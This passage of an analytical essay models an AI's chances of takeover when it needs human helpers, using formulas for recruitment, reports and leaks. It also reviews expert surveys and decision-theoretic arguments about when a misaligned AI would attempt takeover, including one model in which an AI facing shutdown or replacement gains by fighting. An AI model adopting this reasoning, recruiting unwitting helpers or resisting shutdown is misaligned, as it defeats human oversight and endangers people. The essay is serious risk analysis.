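The quantity *krf/a* is the number of plan-ending reports the AI should expect while filling all *k* roles, if it could keep going after each one. Filling a role takes 1/*a* approaches on average, and each approach has probability *rf* of producing a report that ends the plan. The AI's chance of success is about 90% if the expected number is 0.1, about 37% if it is 1, and about 5% if it is 3. The sceptic's objection is therefore strong when *krf/a* is well above 1 and weak when it is well below.

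Suppose a plan has six roles, an acceptance rate of 10%, a report rate of 2%, and a 50% chance that any one report ends the plan. The AI needs to make about 60 approaches, which produce an average of 1.2 reports, 0.6 of which would end the plan. Each row below changes one number.

| Change | Expected plan-ending reports | Chance of filling every role |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 6, a = 10%, r = 2%, f = 50%) | 0.6 | 56% |
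| k = 30 | 3 | 6% |
| a = 2% | 3 | 9% |
| f = 100% | 1.2 | 33% |
| f = 5% | 0.06 | 94% |

The value of krf/a doubles if the number of roles, the report rate or the stopping probability doubles, or if the acceptance rate halves. No input is inherently more important than the others, so the one most worth arguing about is the one people know least about.

### What a sceptic and a defender would enter

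A sceptic might choose 30 roles, because Fodor's examples suggest that new technology takes a large workforce. The sceptic might also choose an acceptance rate of 2%, because some of those people would have to take real risks or do skilled work reliably. With the other two numbers unchanged, the plan's chance of success is about one in 190,000. A sceptic who also expected a warning shot would raise *r* and *f* and get an even lower chance of success.

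A defender might choose two roles, because a very capable AI could do most of the work itself. Because the tasks would look ordinary, the defender might also set the acceptance rate at 30%, the report rate at 1%, and the chance that a report ends the plan at 5%. With these values, the AI has a 99.7% chance of success.

None of these numbers is absurd, yet each side ends up nearly certain. Each side's choices depend on how it pictures the helpers, so this is not just the problem with multiplying middling probabilities. Someone who pictures accomplices in a crime will expect few to agree, many to call the police, and the police to take the calls seriously. Someone who pictures couriers will expect the opposite on all three.

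The table uses the ranges estimated earlier for each kind of helper to show how much this matters. It gives the expected number of plan-ending reports for a single role, rf/a. The middle column uses the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, so a range of 0.01% to 1% becomes 0.1%.

| Kind of helper | Best case for the AI | Middle | Worst case for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting helper | under 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
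| Paid helper who asks no questions | 0.00002 | 0.003 | 0.7 |
| Knowing accomplice | 0.05 | 14 | 4,000 |

A plan that needs one knowing accomplice has about a 7% chance of finding one at the middle values, while a plan that needs a hundred unwitting helpers has about a 37% chance of filling every role even in the worst case for the AI. So a reader judging a scenario should pay much more attention to the number of knowing accomplices it needs than to the total number of helpers.

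That count can reverse first impressions. Fodor's large workforce is a weak obstacle if its members think they are doing an ordinary job, although the years their work would take remain a problem for the AI. Karnofsky's much smaller group of allies is more exposed, at least until the AIs in his scenario are secure enough to recruit openly.

The figures for unwitting helpers depend on the assumption that the authorities rarely connect an odd job with an AI. If every report ended the plan, the chance of success in the worst case for six unwitting helpers would fall from 94% to the 33% calculated earlier.

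The range for knowing accomplices is so wide that its middle value deserves little trust. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability can mislead. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Similarly, because so little has been measured, the chance that a plan with one knowing accomplice fills that role is somewhere between 0.02% and 95%.

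### Leaks, shortages and shared causes

Leaks by people already recruited add a second term. If each recruit has a probability *q* of leaking per year and must keep quiet for an average of T years, the expected number of plan-ending disclosures is roughly:

k × (rf/a + qfT)

In the illustration, a leak rate of 2% a year over six months raises the total only from 0.6 to 0.63. A leak rate of 20% a year over two years raises it to 1.8, and the plan's chance of success falls from 56% to 17%. A more persuasive AI would have to ask fewer people, which would lower the first term, but it would lower the second only if it also made recruits more discreet.

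The formula fails when the AI runs out of people to ask. If only five people could fill one of the six roles in the illustration, the chance of filling them all drops from 56% to about 25%. The expected number of plan-ending reports also falls, because the AI approaches fewer people. A low krf/a is therefore a good sign for the AI only if it has enough candidates.

Dependence between approaches can raise or lower the AI's chance of success. A report that doesn't end the plan may still make people more wary, which would raise *r* and *f* for every later approach. The formula holds both constant, so in that case it overestimates the AI's chance of success.

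Uncertainty about the numbers acts as a common cause and has the opposite effect. If krf/a is equally likely to be 0.06 or 6, the plan's chance of success is about 47%, whereas using the average of about 3 gives 5%. A sceptic who enters only a best guess for each input will generally get too low an answer.

### What people say they disagree about

The defender who imagined a superintelligence recruiting openly also turned that thought experiment into a Twitter poll in 2023. Respondents were asked to judge each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones had worked. The AI's steps included making money, getting people to do things for money or other reasons, stopping rival AIs from existing, accumulating power, having its people take control, and killing everyone.

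They were even more confident that the AI could get people to do things than that it could make money. They most doubted that it could stop rival AIs, which 48.6% thought would probably fail and 43.7% thought would probably work. As for the whole plan, 34.1% thought the AI would probably succeed and 49.1% thought it would probably fail.

Multiplying the answers for the ten steps would have given the AI much worse odds than that. The author inferred that mostly the same 30% of respondents had rejected each of the last five steps, so multiplying would wrongly count their doubts five times.

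The respondents were followers of one writer, who doubted that they had really assumed the earlier steps. About a third thought humans would survive even an AI that wanted them dead and already controlled all the important infrastructure. Still, the poll suggests that for people who accept that the AI is superintelligent, the difficulty of finding willing helpers is not their main reason for doubting a takeover. Many of them doubt that it would be the only superintelligent AI.

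In a more careful study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI discuss its risks for eight weeks in 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

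Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. The concerned group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Most of their written disagreement was about four subjects:

1. how soon AI will be far more capable than humans
2. how often AIs will have goals that give them a reason to kill everyone
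3. whether killing everyone will remain very difficult
4. whether society will respond adequately

The fourth is close to a dispute about *f*. One sceptic compared people to an immune system, which reacts when something harmful appears. The concerned participants replied that regulation usually comes after an incident, and that companies have strong incentives to continue. The four don't include how willing strangers would be to help an AI.

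The study's definition of catastrophe is narrower than takeover, covering only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI that ruled over a large and productive human population wouldn't count. Rosenberg and colleagues came closer to takeover by asking when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Yet both groups gave a median probability of about 90% that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics expected very capable AI but thought it would take centuries more for it to be in charge.

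Few events before 2030 seemed likely to bring the groups together. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the researchers expected learning whether this had happened to close only about 5% of the gap. Eight of 11 sceptics said a series of escalating warning shots would make them more worried, and two said less. Among seven concerned participants, three said more and four said less. A failed attack is evidence that AIs will try to take over, but it may also prompt people to prepare.

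Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) didn't measure whether a participant's answers to different questions tended to rise and fall together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* lists this among the problems for future research. Without that measurement, nobody can combine the individual disagreements into an explanation of the whole gap.

Newer surveys point to the same dispute about society's response. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress is rapid up to 2030. If progress is slow, the figure was 2%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective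 rules before one on that scale. The median expert thought a smaller disaster likely, giving a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

Past accuracy doesn't show whether to believe superforecasters or experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate.

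### An AI that could fail might not try

So far the AI has always made the attempt. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks when an attempt would be rational for it, and lists five factors:

- how satisfied it would be with its best option short of takeover
- how much it would value having taken over
- how much it would dislike what it had to do along the way
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
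- how much it would dislike having tried and failed

Put roughly into symbols, let S be the value to the AI of a successful takeover after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means, F the value of a failed attempt, and B the value of its best alternative. If S is greater than F, it should try only when its chance of success, p, satisfies:

p > (B − F)/(S − F)

If failure is worth 0 to the AI and success is worth 100, a takeover attempt needs a better than 50% chance of success to beat an alternative worth 50, and a better than 95% chance to beat one worth 95.

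Carlsmith observes that the classic argument for AI risk, as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom present it, relies heavily on the AI being able to take over very easily and by many routes. Such an AI hardly has to consider failure. It can also avoid most things it is unwilling to do, because there will probably be a route that involves no lying or killing, or none that it recognises as such. Even a slight preference for being in charge is then enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. Carlsmith points out that this plan loses its appeal if there is even a 1% risk that people will respond by shutting the AI down and destroying the paperclip.

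A plan that depends on several knowing accomplices is neither easy nor nearly certain to work, so a defender who describes one can't use the classic argument to conclude that the AI would obviously try. The defender has to show that the AI wants control badly enough to accept the odds, or that it has easier plans. Yudkowsky would say it has easier plans. In a later essay, Carlsmith calls it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have an overwhelming advantage if progress were very fast, but he doesn't think it is obvious. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people could have used them to improve security and monitoring.

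The stopping probability *f* then affects both the plan's chance of success and whether the AI attempts it. In the six-role illustration, raising *f* from 50% to 100% lowers the chance of success from 56% to 33%. An AI that needs better than even odds would no longer have a reason to try, so the risk from that plan falls to zero.

Matthew Barnett makes a similar case in a comment on Carlsmith's post. He argues that violent takeover is risky because others could discover the plan early, catch the AI coordinating with other AIs and humans, or defeat it in the resulting war. Instead, an AI could lawfully build wealth by selling its work and buy much of what it wanted. He adds that other AIs would have their own reasons to resist a takeover, which fits the poll respondents' doubts about eliminating rivals.

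Barnett's first point restates the exposure problem from the AI's side, and it is strongest when the AI has human accomplices who know the plan. His alternative is less secure because it requires people to let AIs own property or earn money for themselves, and AIs that accumulate wealth lawfully could still end up with control that humans cannot take back. Barnett considers such a peaceful outcome much better than a violent one. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, objected that war harmed early humans too, yet they contributed heavily to the extinction of the Neanderthals. Barnett accepted that such things happen but denied that they happen by default.

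### Deterring an AI that expects replacement

Deterrence depends on the AI having something to lose. Developers regularly replace their models, so a misaligned AI may expect to lose its influence even if it behaves perfectly.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models this choice. At each step, an obedient AI receives a reward of 1, values the next step at 99% of the present one, and has some fixed chance of permanent shutdown. If that chance is 1%, obedience is worth:

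1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

A takeover removes the danger of shutdown and is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the conflict. The AI therefore gains by fighting unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' worth of reward.

Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, whereas the objection is that needing human helpers makes success improbable. If an attempt can fail, failure means shutdown, and the conflict does the AI no other harm, then the AI should try when its chance of success is more than the value of obedience divided by 99.

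| Chance of shutdown at each step if it obeys | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |

An AI that expects to survive would reject the six-role plan at a 56% chance of success, but one that expects to be replaced soon would accept it even at 33%. So deterrence can fail even when the sceptic is right that the plan will probably not work.

The model assumes that the AI cares about its own continued operation. An AI that cares about some outcome in the world might not mind being replaced by a successor that wanted the same thing. Waiting for a more capable successor could then be better than a risky attempt. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In its story, one such AI never attempts a takeover because no opportunity is worth the risk of getting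 caught, but a more capable model replaces it and eventually takes over.

Redwood Research doubts that an early AI could count on its successors to share its goals. It proposes that developers make the AI a better offer by paying it, through a foundation that represents its interests, to reveal its misalignment and help make later models safe. Such a deal raises B in the inequality above. The main difficulty is that the AI can't be sure people will keep their promise. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the obstacles as roughly multiplicative but argues that few of them rule out a deal entirely, so a generous offer can partly make up for low credibility.

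Without such an offer, AIs facing replacement might make many attempts with poor odds. If ten successive models each tried a plan with a 5% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. It would be lower if people learned from each failure.
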